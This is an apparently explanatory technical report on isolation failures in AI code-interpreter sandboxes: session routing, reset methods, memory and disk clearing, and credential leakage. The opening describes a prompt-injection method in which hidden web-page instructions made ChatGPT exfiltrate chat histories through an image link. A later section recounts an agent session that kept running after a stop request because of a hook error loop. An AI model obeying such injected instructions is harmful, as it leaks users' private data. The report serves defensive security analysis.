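To steal the data, the stranger would need both access to it and a way to get it out of ChatGPT. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A New Era in LLM Security*, demonstrated one such way for chat histories. Instructions hidden in a web page made ChatGPT save the conversation to an online document and then display an image whose address included the document's link. Loading the image sent the link to the researchers' server. They didn't use this method to extract files from a sandbox, but their result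 suggests that getting data out was realistic at the time.

The leak Rehberger found was between applications that the same person used, some of which strangers had written. Each user still had a separate container, so one user could not use the fault to read another's files directly.

Users had little control over how long the exposure lasted. Rehberger observed that the container reset after some idle time, removing all the files, but he couldn't determine exactly how long that took. Users could not trigger a reset themselves. Rehberger had previously used the command `%reset -f`, which seemed to force one, but it had stopped working. Users could only ask for a list of the files in `/mnt/data` and delete any that should not be there.

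OpenAI confirmed that the report described a security problem but did not answer Rehberger's later questions about progress. He published after more than 90 days, in line with usual disclosure practice. By then OpenAI had switched the code interpreter off by default for new GPTs, which reduced the number of GPTs with access but did not isolate those GPTs from one another. Rehberger had recommended a separate container for every GPT session. According to his post, OpenAI addressed the fault in May 2024, about six months after his report, but the post gives no technical details.

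### A deleted conversation with a live sandbox

Wu and colleagues tested a related case in the same period. A user uploaded a file named `secret.txt` in one ChatGPT conversation and then closed and deleted that conversation. The user opened a new conversation and asked for the contents of `/mnt/data`. The file was still there, even when the second conversation took place on another device.

Deleting the conversation had therefore not deleted the sandbox. Data stored in the browser is unlikely to have been responsible, because the device had changed. Together with Rehberger's result, this suggests that OpenAI routed requests to containers by user account, regardless of the conversation.

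Wu and colleagues describe how this could cause a leak without any attacker. A user deletes a conversation about confidential files, believing that this also deletes the files. In a new conversation, the user uploads public datasets and asks ChatGPT to merge everything in the folder into one document. The merged document includes the confidential files, and the user sends it to other people.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Wu and colleagues' finding as a lack of file isolation between sessions, which allowed one session to access files uploaded in another. This is accurate, but it omits that both sessions belonged to the same user, which can make the finding sound broader than it was. Wu and colleagues did not show that a second user could open `secret.txt`. They also describe a single scenario and don't say how much time passed between the deletion and the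 second listing, so their result doesn't establish how long the file would have remained.

*SandboxEval* is a set of 51 tests of what untrusted code can do inside an environment. Rabin and colleagues ran it on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems. The tests include obtaining the hostname and listing files, as Rehberger did, but each test examines one environment at a time, so the set doesn't test routing. Rehberger's finding came from comparing the results in two conversations, and an operator that wants to check its own routing has to do the same.

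### When a company's name is the identifier

Suppose the human-resources application runs on Azure, and its developers want each customer company to have its own sandbox. They use the company's name as the session identifier, so a customer called Northfield gets the identifier `northfield`.

At 10:00 the payroll manager uploads her salary spreadsheet, `staff.csv`, and asks for the medians. Azure finds no live session called `northfield`, so it allocates one and runs the script. At 10:04 a warehouse supervisor at the same company opens his own conversation, uploads a list of shifts and asks the application to combine all the files it has into one table. The application sends the code to `northfield`, and Azure runs it in the session that is already live. The script reads both files, so the supervisor's table includes the salaries.

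Azure has worked as documented. Hyper-V has kept Northfield's session separate from all others, and no other company can see the salaries. The developers assigned two people to one session, and Azure had no information it could have used to detect the mistake.

The two employees can also damage each other's work. If the supervisor uploads a file that is also called `staff.csv`, it may replace the manager's file. The manager's next question would then produce an error or, worse, a plausible answer from the wrong data. A request from either employee also restarts the idle timer, so if the supervisor works through the afternoon, the manager's salary data can remain available long after she has gone home.

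Testing could easily miss the fault, because files mix only when people from the same company use the application at nearly the same time. With a five-minute idle period, two employees who use it half an hour apart would each get a fresh session, and a developer who tried it alone would see nothing wrong. Overlapping use becomes more common as the product gains users.

### Separating users with better identifiers

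The direct remedy is to use a different identifier for each user and task. This prevents the manager's session from merging with the supervisor's. It also prevents old confidential files from one of the manager's tasks from ending up in a new document for another, the accident that Wu and colleagues described. A third party's tool also can't reach files that the manager uploaded for something else, provided the operator treats each use of that tool as a separate task.

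Identifiers should also be random, so that nobody can guess one. If the application used six-digit employee numbers and accepted an identifier from the browser, an attacker would have at most a million possibilities to try. A random 128-bit value, written as 32 hexadecimal characters, fits within Azure's limit and has 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. If *n* sessions are live and an attacker makes *k* guesses, the chance of finding any session is at most

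*kn* / 2<sup>128</sup>.

An Azure pool can have up to 600 allocated sessions at once. Even with that many, a billion guesses a second for a year would have only about a 6 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of matching one. The random values must come from a cryptographic generator, as Microsoft advises. Cloudflare's sample for per-session names combines the time with JavaScript's ordinary random function, which avoids most accidental duplicates but isn't designed to withstand guessing.

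Randomness doesn't help if an attacker obtains the identifier without guessing it. The operator should therefore keep it on the server, in a record that links it to an authenticated user and a task. The browser sends only the manager's login and the conversation she has open. The server checks that the conversation belongs to her, looks up the sandbox identifier and contacts the sandbox provider. A user can't substitute someone else's sandbox identifier because the application never accepts one from the browser.

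Cloudflare recommends "clear, predictable naming schemes", while Microsoft wants identifiers to be unpredictable. A predictable name is reasonably safe if the server always derives it from a verified identity. But developers sometimes forget to check identity when they add a feature, and a random identifier then limits the damage.

Microsoft advises operators not to expose identifiers in web addresses or logs, but Azure's interface requires the identifier in the request's address, and many programs log the addresses they contact. Operators can't avoid putting the identifier in the address, but they can remove it from their logs. A leaked identifier isn't enough on its own, because Azure also requires the pool's access token. If the token leaks, good identifiers offer much less protection, since Microsoft's *Use session pools in Azure Container Apps* lists a command that returns all the sessions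 in a pool.

These measures protect against the operator's own mistakes on platforms where the operator controls the routing. They would not have helped a ChatGPT user in 2023, because OpenAI chose the container and the user had no identifier to change.

Giving every task its own session also reduces the number of tasks a pool can handle, which helps to explain why operators share sandboxes. Suppose each task takes five minutes and the pool's idle period is one hour. Each session then occupies one of the pool's 600 places for 65 minutes, and the pool can handle about 550 tasks an hour. If the application deletes each session as soon as its task is finished, the limit rises to 7,200. *Use session pools in Azure Container Apps* lists a command to terminate and delete a session. Microsoft's separate guide to code interpreter sessions omits it from its command list, so operators who read only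 that guide might wrongly think they have to wait for the idle timer.

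## Clearing a sandbox that keeps running

Providers and operators can clean a sandbox and reuse it for the next task instead of deleting the session and using another sandbox. They may clear the variables, restart the interpreter, open a new shell, empty the working directory, or return a worker process to a warm pool. The sandbox keeps running throughout, so anything the cleaning misses is still there when the next task begins.

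### Why providers reuse sandboxes

An empty sandbox starts quickly. InfoQ (2026), reporting on Cloudflare's sandboxes, notes that a competitor, Daytona, claims to create one in under 90 milliseconds. But the salary application also needs its libraries and settings, which take longer to prepare. InfoQ reports that building an environment on Cloudflare takes 30 seconds from scratch, while restoring it from a backup takes 2 seconds. If the manager's script runs for 2 seconds, she would wait 32 seconds for her medians with a build from scratch. At 1,000 questions a day, the builds alone would take more than eight hours of machine time.

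Fastly, which runs customers' code in response to web requests, lets customers switch on reusable sandboxes. According to Fastly's *Sandbox Execution Lifecycle*, a reusable sandbox accepts a new request only after the program has finished with the previous one. If another request arrives in the meantime, Fastly starts a new sandbox. This rule keeps simultaneous requests in separate sandboxes, but it doesn't determine what data an earlier request leaves for the next one.

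Build tools have the same problem when they keep worker processes alive between jobs to save start-up time. VirtusLab's *Worker State Isolation* warns that a later request can inherit memory, caches, temporary files and the current directory from an earlier one. In VirtusLab's view, each request must produce the same result regardless of which requests the process served before, not just finish without errors. That is a good standard for code interpreters too, because it covers wrong answers as well as leaked data.

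### Five changes and what removes them

Suppose the manager's session makes five changes to its sandbox:

1. It loads the 400 salaries into a Python variable called `staff`.
2. It alters an imported module in memory. The manager's spreadsheet writes four thousand as 4.000, so the model replaces `read_csv`, the function with which the data library pandas loads tables, with a version that ignores full stops in numbers.
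3. It edits a chart package on disk, so that charts show amounts in euros.
4. It starts a file converter in the background, which holds some of the rows in its own memory.
5. It writes a tidied table to `/tmp/staff_clean.csv`.

The table assumes that the chart package and `/tmp` are outside the working directory, as they normally are.

| Reset | Variable | Altered `read_csv` | Edited package | File converter | File in `/tmp` |
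|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing variables | Gone | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Restarting the interpreter | Gone | Gone | Survives | Usually survives | Survives |
| Opening a new shell | Survives in the old interpreter | Survives in the old interpreter | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Emptying the working directory | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
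| Returning the worker to a pool, with no other cleaning | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

In a standard Jupyter notebook, the command `%reset -f`, which Rehberger once used in ChatGPT, removes user-defined names. But Python keeps imported modules in a separate register, so a later `import pandas` returns the module already there, with its altered function. If the warehouse supervisor's code runs in this interpreter next, a 7.5-hour shift in his file becomes 75 hours. He hasn't seen any salaries, but his totals are wrong, and the cause isn't in his own script.

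Restarting the interpreter ends its process, and the operating system reclaims the memory. The new process loads pandas and the chart package from disk, where `read_csv` is unchanged but the chart package still contains the edit. The file converter is a separate process, and on Linux a child process doesn't automatically end with its parent, so the converter may keep running unless the restart routine finds and stops it.

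Opening a new shell, such as a new Cloudflare session, does not delete files or stop running processes. Cloudflare notes that all processes in a container can also connect to the same local network ports. So if the converter accepts requests on a local port, the supervisor's code could get salary rows from it without opening any file.

Emptying the working directory deletes the uploaded spreadsheet, which may be the most sensitive file in the sandbox. But on Linux, a program that already has a file open can keep reading it after it is deleted, so the converter may still have access to the whole spreadsheet. Returning a worker to a pool changes only the record of who is using it, unless the provider also does some cleaning.

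Each of these resets clears only what is on a written or implicit list, such as certain variables, a process or a folder, and leaves everything else in place. The *Object Reuse Guide* recommended listing every storage object in an operating system, but operating system designers knew what kinds of object users could create. A code interpreter runs previously unseen programs, and the packages they use can create their own caches, helper processes and settings files. If an operator adds `/tmp` to the list after an incident, the next package may still write somewhere else.

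### The leak between Cloudflare's code contexts

Cloudflare's code interpreter runs code in "contexts", and one sandbox can hold several. Cloudflare explains that variables and imports persist within a context from one call to the next, as they would in a Jupyter notebook. In 2025, they also passed from one context to another, which should not happen.

In a pull request proposing changes to its guides, dated 25 November 2025, Cloudflare (2025) describes "a critical bug where code contexts leaked state after multiple executions". An automated agent wrote the text, which gives more detail about the repair than the bug. Each context now gets its own executor process to run its code, keeps that process until the context is deleted, and runs only one piece of code at a time. Cloudflare also removed the size limit on the pool that supplies these processes.

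Judging by the repair, contexts probably borrowed a process from a limited pool for each execution, so a process could run code for one context and later for another, with the first context's variables still in memory. This would explain why the leak needed several executions, since the first few contexts would each have received an unused process. Cloudflare doesn't describe the old design in the pull request, so the details may have been different.

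The contexts belonged to the same sandbox, so this account gives no evidence of a leak between Cloudflare's customers. In the salary application, the damage would have depended on how the operator assigned users to sandboxes. If each user had a separate sandbox, the manager might have come across variables from her own earlier work. If the manager and the supervisor had separate contexts in one sandbox, the supervisor might have been able to print `staff`.

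Cloudflare gave each context its own process, so no context receives a used one. If it had kept the shared pool and cleared each process between contexts, it would have needed a list of what to clear. Daytona also ties the process to the context, shutting down the worker process when its interpreter context is deleted.

However, the wording Cloudflare proposed for its guide overstates the isolation between contexts. A note in *Document code context isolation guarantees* describes each context as "completely isolated from other contexts". This is true of variables, imports and functions, because each context has its own process. But the edited chart package, the file converter and the file in `/tmp` are all outside the interpreter process, so code in any other context of the same sandbox can still reach them. An example added in the same change sets `x` to 1 in one context and to 2 in another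 at the same time, but never reads the values back. It shows that the two contexts can run at once, but not that they are isolated.

Dedicated processes take time to start. Cloudflare's *Releases* records an April 2026 improvement that cut the time for creating ten contexts at once from about five seconds to about half a second. According to commit messages reproduced in *sandbox-sdk* (2026) by the software-analytics company Navigara, Cloudflare's engineers rebuilt the software in July 2026 so that every ordinary command also starts a fresh process instead of relying on an existing shell.

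### Putting a process's memory back

Serverless platforms such as Amazon's Lambda had this problem before code interpreters did, because they reuse processes from one call to the next. *Groundhog* (Alzayat, Mace and colleagues, 2023) removes what each call leaves in memory while keeping the speed of reuse. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a system that restores a shared runtime between calls.

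The idea is simple to state:

1. The process starts and loads its libraries.
2. Before any private data arrives, the system saves a copy of the process's memory.
3. The process handles one request and may change anything in its memory.
4. The system restores the memory to the saved state, and only then lets the next request in.

Restoring the saved copy removes the need for a list of variables, because the copy defines the clean state. If the manager's task ran in such a process, the restore would remove `staff` and bring back the original `read_csv`, even though nobody had thought to check it. It would also undo changes to a library's undocumented internal caches.

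But restoring a process's memory doesn't restore anything outside that process. The edited package and the file in `/tmp` are on disk, and the file converter has its own memory. A memory restore would therefore give the same results in the table above as restarting the interpreter. Its advantage over a restart is that the libraries are already loaded.

Choosing when to restore memory is also harder for a code interpreter than for a serverless function. A well-written function doesn't rely on anything left in memory from its last call, so the system can restore its memory between calls. The manager, however, wants her table to stay loaded between questions, so a provider using this method for a persistent interpreter would have to restore memory only between users or tasks. It would then depend on the operator's identifiers to tell when one task had ended and another had begun.

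### Replacing the state around a running program

CUA-Sandbox extends the idea from one process to whole websites and desktops. Yan and colleagues built it for training agents that use computers. Such an agent may attempt the same shopping task many times, and each attempt must begin with an empty cart. The usual method is to start a separate web server and database in Docker containers for each attempt. CUA-Sandbox instead keeps one set of programs running and gives each attempt a private "capsule" for its changes.

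For a resource *k*, such as the shop's database, the agent in environment *i* sees

*V*<sub>i,k</sub> = *b*<sub>k</sub> ⊕ *δ*<sub>i,k</sub>,

where *b*<sub>k</sub> is the original data, which no attempt can alter, *δ*<sub>i,k</sub> holds this environment's own changes, and ⊕ means that the changes lie on top of the original. To reset the cart, the system doesn't have to search the database for products that the agent added. It gives the environment a new, empty set of changes.

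The switch itself can go wrong, because a delayed request from the old attempt might arrive after the new one has begun. Yan and colleagues therefore carry it out in stages:

1. The system stops new input to the environment and waits for requests and background work already under way to finish.
2. It prepares a clean database branch, clean files and clean session data, while the old state remains in place.
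3. It recreates temporary resources, such as the display, and checks that every part is ready.
4. It switches the environment to all the new parts at once, and rejects any late request that belongs to the old version.

If a step fails before the switch, the old version stays in place. The system never mixes parts of the old and new versions, such as a new database with an old browser session.

Yan and colleagues tested the switch in 100 stress trials. With the full procedure, no trial mixed old and new parts, and the system never switched while requests were still running. It also rejected all 100 requests that arrived while input was stopped. When they left out the staging and switched directly, both faults occurred in every trial. This suggests that they had designed the trials to provoke the faults, so the result doesn't show how common the faults would be in normal use. The full procedure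 could also still fail occasionally, since zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

How much reset time this saves depends heavily on the application. Resets were 7.29 times as fast as with the usual containers for a copy of the forum Reddit, but only 1.03 times as fast for one of the shopping sites. Thorough cleaning reduces the gain. In one task, 1.1 seconds of a 3.0-second reset were spent resetting state outside the database. Saving memory is a stronger reason to share programs. With eight environments running on WebArena, a set of test websites, each needed about 464 MiB, compared with 2,103 MiB with Docker.

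This design still starts from a list of the databases, files, browser profiles and other resources that a task can change, which Yan and colleagues call a resource contract. The design handles omissions from this list more safely than an ordinary clean-up script does. A general file layer catches writes to files that the contract doesn't name individually, and any resource that can't be tied securely to one environment gets a private copy. The remaining danger is an unnoticed change inside a shared program. For example, if `read_csv` were altered in a shared server process, each environment could have its own files and still run the same faulty function.

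Yan and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a process doesn't by itself establish isolation, and they call for tests with more varied changes. They give the example of a document editor that still has the old document open in memory. Even if a clean file is put on disk, the editor's next save could write the old text back. The experiments are also limited as evidence for payroll data because their environments served a single training system. The stress trials measured coordination, not whether the environments could stop one customer from trying to read another's data and succeeding.

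### Choosing what to keep

A reset can also keep only what is on a list and discard everything else. If the list omits something useful, the user loses it, but the next task doesn't inherit it.

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to save memory. An agent's sandbox often sits idle while the model generates the next step, but it still occupies memory. In one traced run, a burst of work raised memory use by 469 MB, and about 150 MB remained in use during the wait that followed. TenonAgent can destroy the sandbox during such a wait and rebuild it when the agent has something to run.

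This is safe only if the agent can continue as though the sandbox had never gone away. Zhang and colleagues set four conditions:

- The software that controls the agent holds the conversation and the record of progress outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a fresh process, and no later action needs a background process, an open connection, a shell session or variables in a running interpreter.
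- Every file that a later action needs is in a designated persistent folder, and the system can rebuild everything else from a standard image.
- The last action and all the processes it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the results.

TenonAgent checks these conditions with fixed rules rather than a language model. It blocks new actions, copies the persistent files to durable storage and saves a recovery record. It destroys the sandbox only after that. If anything fails before the record is safely stored, the sandbox stays. If the rebuild fails later, the agent must wait while the system retries, because continuing in an incomplete environment could silently change its results.

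The conditions usually held. In live runs on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, agents took 1,953 actions on average, and TenonAgent could safely have discarded the sandbox after 93.4% of them. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, it could have done so after 100%. Both figures are for agents that already ran each action as a separate process. A code interpreter that keeps the salary table loaded in a variable would fail the second condition after the manager's first question, so TenonAgent would have to leave its sandbox running.

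Of the five changes, a rebuild would remove `staff`, the altered `read_csv` and the converter. It would also remove the edited package and the file in `/tmp`, unless either was in a persistent folder. TenonAgent would not discard the sandbox until the converter had finished. Files in a persistent folder are restored by design, which is right for the same agent but would be wrong for a different user. The rebuild frees memory on the machine, but it also copies those files to durable storage before destroying the originals, so an operator that wants to delete payroll data would have one more place to clear.

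### New sandboxes from a used pool

Full replacement removes leftovers inside the sandbox that no one has listed, so it is the obvious fix for the weakness of cleaning, but it takes time. TenonAgent spent 805 seconds on 397 teardowns and the related rebuilding on SWE-bench, or about 2 seconds each. On ScienceAgentBench, the average was about 4.3 seconds. This delay may matter little when an agent works for an hour, but a manager who asks ten short questions would notice it each time.

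Warm pools hide the delay, and Cloudflare added an optional one in April 2026. However, a provider could also fill its pool with used sandboxes that it has cleaned. The next user would get a new session with a new identifier, but the sandbox would still contain anything the clearing routine had missed, which could include all five changes in the table.

Providers' descriptions don't always make clear whether their pools hold only unused sandboxes or also used ones that have been cleaned. Microsoft calls the sessions in its Azure pool "unallocated", which could describe either, but it also writes that it destroys idle sessions, so reuse seems unlikely there. According to the commit messages on Navigara's page, Cloudflare's engineers made a related change in July 2026 to destroy discarded warm containers fully before releasing their capacity. An operator comparing providers should ask whether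 a sandbox that has run any customer's code can ever return to the pool and, if so, what the provider clears first.

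## Destroying a sandbox and what can remain on the host

A provider that destroys a sandbox doesn't need to track which variables, packages or files the last task changed. But the sandbox's memory, disk blocks and network address belong to the host, which will reuse them for other sandboxes. Any credentials inside the sandbox came from a separate service, which may still accept them after the sandbox is destroyed. Destroying a sandbox therefore takes several steps, and a provider can complete some without the others.

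### The order of a teardown

Suppose the manager's sandbox is a microVM and her session times out at 12:05. The table gives a plausible order for the teardown, although providers may combine or reorder steps.

| Step | What should happen | What "sanitized" can mean here | If the step is late or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop request | A timer or the operator tells the control plane to end the session | Nothing yet | The sandbox stays available to anyone with its identifier |
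| Control plane's record | The provider marks the session as terminated and refuses its identifier | The session is unusable | New requests can still reach the old sandbox |
| Processes | The host ends the microVM and everything running in it | No code from the session is running | The code can keep reading files, sending data and spending money |
| Memory | The host takes back the memory and overwrites it | The host overwrites it on release, or only before the next use | Another workload could receive the salaries |
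| Disk | The host overwrites the blocks or destroys their encryption key | The blocks are blank, or nobody can decrypt them | Whoever gets the raw blocks could recover the spreadsheet |
| Network | The host closes connections and takes back the address | The sandbox has no route in or out | Running code can still send data, and the address's next holder may inherit access |
| Credentials | The issuer revokes them, or they expire | No copy works any longer | A copy outside the sandbox still opens the operator's files |

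The second and third steps usually happen on different computers. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes this for EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, called instances. The control plane relays the command to terminate an instance, and the physical server running it must carry it out. If the control plane updates its record before the server has finished, the record shows the instance as terminated while it is still running.

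A host can shut down a sandbox gracefully or by force. In a graceful shutdown, it signals the programs inside to exit and gives them time to save their work, but the shutdown can stall if a program doesn't exit. In a forced shutdown, the host kills the microVM's process from outside, whatever the programs are doing.

### A terminated session that kept running

This seems to have happened on AgentCore Runtime, AWS's service for running whole agents. According to *Stop a running session*, the stop operation "instantly terminates" a session. AWS recommends it for several purposes, including ending unresponsive or stalled sessions.

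In the GitHub report *Runaway Agent Issue*, an operator describes a session that didn't end this way. The report is undated, but it involves a persistent volume, so the operator probably wrote it after AWS introduced persistent session storage for the runtime, as a preview, in March 2026.

The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a hook, a small script that runs when the agent stops. The hook failed, and its error message went back to the agent as a new prompt. The agent responded and stopped again, which produced another error. This loop ran for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. The operator tried several ways to end it:

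1. The operator looked for a command to list the runtime's active sessions, but AWS didn't offer one.
2. The operator sent a stop request with the session's identifier. AWS replied that the session was not found or had been terminated, yet the microVM kept calling the model.
3. The operator considered deploying a new version of the agent, but AgentCore waits for a busy agent to become idle before applying an update, and this one never did.

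A shutdown had apparently begun but was stuck while AgentCore tried to back up the persistent volume before ending the microVM. The log repeated the message "Write failed: waiting to be backed up", and the agent treated each one as another prompt, answering "OK" or "Noted".

The operator finally blocked access to the model service for the agent's role, the set of permissions it ran under. The block took effect in 30 to 60 seconds, and the agent's next call to the model failed, which ended the loop. Blocking the role would have broken every other session that used it, so the operator considers the method unacceptable in production.

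This is one user's account, with no reply from AWS. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for April and May 2026 announce no command to list runtime sessions or force them to stop. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* supports part of the account, stating that existing sessions keep their old code after an update until they terminate.

The reply to the stop request doesn't prove that the session had ended, because AWS returns the same error when it can't find a session, such as when the identifier is mistyped. The backup messages make the operator's explanation more likely, since they suggest that AgentCore had already started shutting the session down. The operator blames the stuck backup on the agent's constant writing, but the log shows writes failing, so something else may have caused it. The 58 minutes cover the whole incident, and the operator doesn't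 say how much of that time came after the control plane had marked the session as terminated.

"Instantly" is hard to reconcile with AWS's other descriptions. When a runtime session reaches a time limit, AWS allows up to 15 seconds for logging and other processes to finish. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (AWS, 2026) describes the runtime saving the session's files to durable storage during a "graceful shutdown". The operator wants a command that kills the microVM immediately, even if a backup is pending. This would sometimes lose work, but for a payroll application, losing a chart is usually better than leaving a sandbox running with salary data in it.

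A bug in an operator's own code can also leave a session running. A sample session manager from AWS passes the variable `endpoint_name` to the stop command without defining it. Unless the developer defines it elsewhere, the call fails, the program prints an error and continues, and the microVM runs until a timer ends it. At the rate in the GitHub report, an agent that looped until the default eight-hour limit would cost about $600.

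The report concerns the agent runtime, and the same failure is less likely in AWS's code interpreter. AWS announced the persistent storage for the runtime, so a code interpreter session shouldn't have to wait for this backup. AWS also lets operators list code interpreter sessions, although the listed status is only the control plane's record.

### When the host overwrites memory

A Firecracker microVM runs as a process on its host, so any data in the microVM's memory, such as salaries, is also in that process's memory. When the process ends, Linux returns this memory to a pool of free pages, which are blocks of usually 4,096 bytes. By default, Linux doesn't erase the pages' contents when it frees them.

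When Linux hands the pages out again, any new memory that isn't backed by a file starts out filled with zeros, according to the Linux manual's *mmap(2)*. Linux can skip this step for speed only if the kernel was built to allow it, which is normal only on embedded devices. Firecracker usually gives a microVM this zero-filled memory, so the next customer's microVM can't read the salaries simply by requesting memory and reading it.

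The salaries might stay in the host's memory for a while. If the manager's microVM ends at 12:05 and the host doesn't reuse one of its pages until 12:40, that page can keep its old contents for 35 minutes. On a quiet machine, it could keep them for days. Other sandboxes can't read free pages, but an administrator or an attacker who had taken over the host's kernel could.

Hosts can close this gap by overwriting memory on release. Alexander Potapenko's 2019 change to the Linux kernel's memory-management code added two settings. With `init_on_alloc`, the kernel fills memory with zeros when allocating it, including most memory that the kernel uses itself. With `init_on_free`, the kernel does this as soon as a program or the kernel releases the memory. Both settings prevent the next user from receiving old data, but only `init_on_free` shortens how long that data stays in memory.

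The second setting, `init_on_free`, also slows the system more. In the developers' tests, it made compiling Linux 8.38% slower, while `init_on_alloc` made no measurable difference to the total time. Both are off by default in the original kernel code, although kernel developer Kees Cook noted in *init_on_alloc/init_on_free boot options* (2020) that several distributions, apparently including Ubuntu and Debian, had turned on `init_on_alloc`. He didn't expect many people to use both.

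On Ghaf, a security-focused platform built on microVMs, the host wipes a microVM's memory when it shuts down and again before that memory is reused. Ghaf's *VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown* explains that keys, tokens and decrypted files may exist only in memory. The setting is in the host's kernel and works whatever operating system the microVM runs.

AWS's promise to sanitize a code interpreter's memory could mean clearing it when the session ends or only before the memory is reused. AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon EC2* is more specific about EC2: the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, sets an instance's memory to zero before allocating it to a new instance. This prevents the next customer from reading the old data, but it doesn't guarantee that the memory is cleared as soon as the old instance stops.

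The EC2 promise also applies to whole instances. If a provider rents an EC2 instance and runs hundreds of microVMs on it one after another, EC2 clears the memory when the instance ends, which may be weeks after the manager's session. Until then, the provider's host kernel has to clear memory between microVMs, and it does so only when memory passes from one process to another. If the provider puts a used microVM back into a warm pool, the microVM's process keeps the same pages, so the kernel does not clear them.

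### Swapped and merged memory

Clearing memory doesn't remove copies of it. When a host runs short of memory, it may move some pages to disk, which is called swapping. If the host swaps out part of the salary table at 11:58, overwriting the microVM's memory at 12:05 doesn't erase the copy on disk. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* (December 2024 copy) advises disabling swapping or using secure swap, because guest memory could otherwise remain on storage devices.

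Hosts can also save memory by merging identical pages. According to *Kernel Samepage Merging (KSM)*, from the virtualization platform Proxmox, the Linux kernel looks for pages with the same contents and makes several virtual machines share one physical copy. If one machine writes to the page, the kernel first gives that machine its own copy. Proxmox enables KSM by default.

Making that copy takes time, which an attacker can measure. The attacker fills a page with a guess, waits for the host to merge it with any identical page, and then writes to it. A slow write suggests that another sandbox holds the same contents. Because the attacker has to guess the whole page, this method is much better for detecting a known document than for discovering unknown information, such as somebody's salary. The Firecracker project strongly recommends turning off page merging on hosts that serve several tenants.

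This may become harder for customers to judge. A proposal from June 2026, bacarrdy's *vmm* (2026), would let hosts merge the memory of Firecracker microVMs. Merging would be off by default, but a provider could turn it on to fit more sandboxes onto a machine, and customers would have no direct way to see this.

### Erasing a disk by destroying its key

A microVM's disk is often one large file on the host. After the host deletes that file, the bytes of a spreadsheet stored in it usually stay on the drive until the host overwrites them. A normal file system doesn't let a program read those old bytes through a new file. A provider that gives sandboxes raw disk blocks has to clear the blocks itself before reusing them, or the next sandbox could read the old data.

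AWS promises that a volume on EBS, its network disk service, is "logically empty" before a customer uses or reuses it. *Data protection in Amazon EC2* defines this as the blocks containing either zeros or cryptographically pseudorandom data. Customers who need a particular method of erasure can overwrite the volume themselves before giving it up.

Overwriting a large drive takes time, so many systems encrypt the data and destroy the key instead. The drive never holds the spreadsheet *m* itself. It holds

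*c* = *E*<sub>K</sub>(*m*),

where *E* is the encryption method and *K* is a secret key. Once every copy of *K* is gone, *c* is useless to anyone who can't guess the key. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so trying a billion billion a second would take more than 10<sup>51</sup> years. Destroying 32 bytes can therefore erase a whole drive almost instantly.

AWS uses this method for the fast local drives attached to many EC2 instances. A hardware module generates a separate encryption key for each customer and volume. When the instance stops, the module destroys the key, and AWS says nobody can recover it. AWS staff can't access the module, and the customer's programs never see the key because a separate card does the encryption.

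Destroying an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. Suppose 200 sandboxes keep their disks on one encrypted volume. When the manager's session ends, the provider can't destroy the volume's key without losing the other 199 disks, so her spreadsheet stays decryptable until the whole host shuts down. To erase each session separately, the provider needs a separate key for each sandbox's disk. The same problem affects encrypted memory. On AWS's Graviton processors, the host destroys the memory keys when it reboots or powers down. This protects the data if someone steals the memory chips, but it doesn't erase a single sandbox's memory when that sandbox ends.

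Destroying a disk's key also leaves behind anything the sandbox wrote elsewhere on the host. For example, text that a microVM sends to Firecracker's serial console, a simulated text terminal, comes out on the host. Firecracker warns that this output could fill the host's storage, but it could also leave salary rows in a log that the teardown does not delete. Firecracker recommends disabling the console in production but notes that code inside the microVM can switch it back on. It also advises hosts that capture the output to limit its size, for example with a buffer that overwrites its oldest contents.

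### Network access and copied credentials

Providers can have the host cut off network access as soon as the session ends, rather than leaving it until last. Code that keeps running by mistake then can't send the salaries anywhere. But a graceful shutdown may need the network to save files, so the host would have to keep a route to its own storage open while closing the rest.

After the teardown, the provider may give the sandbox's network address to another customer's sandbox. If the operator's staff database accepts connections from that address without a password, the other customer's sandbox could then reach the database. Operators can avoid this by requiring credentials and never treating an address as proof of identity.

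But credentials can also remain valid after the sandbox is destroyed. An operator can give a custom AWS code interpreter a role that lets its code, for example, fetch spreadsheets from the file store S3. AWS supplies temporary credentials for that role inside the microVM. *Sandboxed to Compromised*, by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, reports that code in the interpreter could read these credentials, even in the network mode that AWS describes as having "complete isolation with no external network access". AWS filtered out the most obvious requests, but Sonrai easily bypassed the filter.

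Sonrai then used the credentials on a computer outside the sandbox and reached AWS services that the interpreter couldn't. Blocking the sandbox's network access doesn't prevent this, because a code interpreter still has to return its output, and credentials are short pieces of text that the output can include.

Destroying the microVM doesn't cancel copied credentials. When a service receives a request signed with them, it checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's permissions. It doesn't check whether the microVM that received them still exists. Suppose AWS issues credentials at 11:50 that are valid for an hour, and the manager's sandbox ends at 12:05. Anyone who copied the credentials can use them until 12:50, unless the operator revokes them or changes the role's permissions.

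Changing the role's permissions affects every session that uses the role, as the operator of the runaway agent found. That operator recommends a separate role for each runtime, which limits the damage. The same precaution makes sense for code interpreters, though one that only needs to calculate medians from an uploaded file may not need a role at all.

Misuse could also be hard to notice. According to Sonrai Security, AWS's activity log doesn't record calls to code interpreters by default, and it attributes anything done with copied credentials to the interpreter. If a thief used those credentials to read payroll files from S3, the access could look much like the interpreter's normal activity.

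AWS told Sonrai that access to the credentials was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for not giving their interpreters excessive permissions. It also published a guide, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can access the credentials, whatever the network mode. AWS has a point, since code that fetches files from S3 has to authenticate somehow. But a customer could easily have taken "complete isolation" to mean that the credentials couldn't leave the sandbox.

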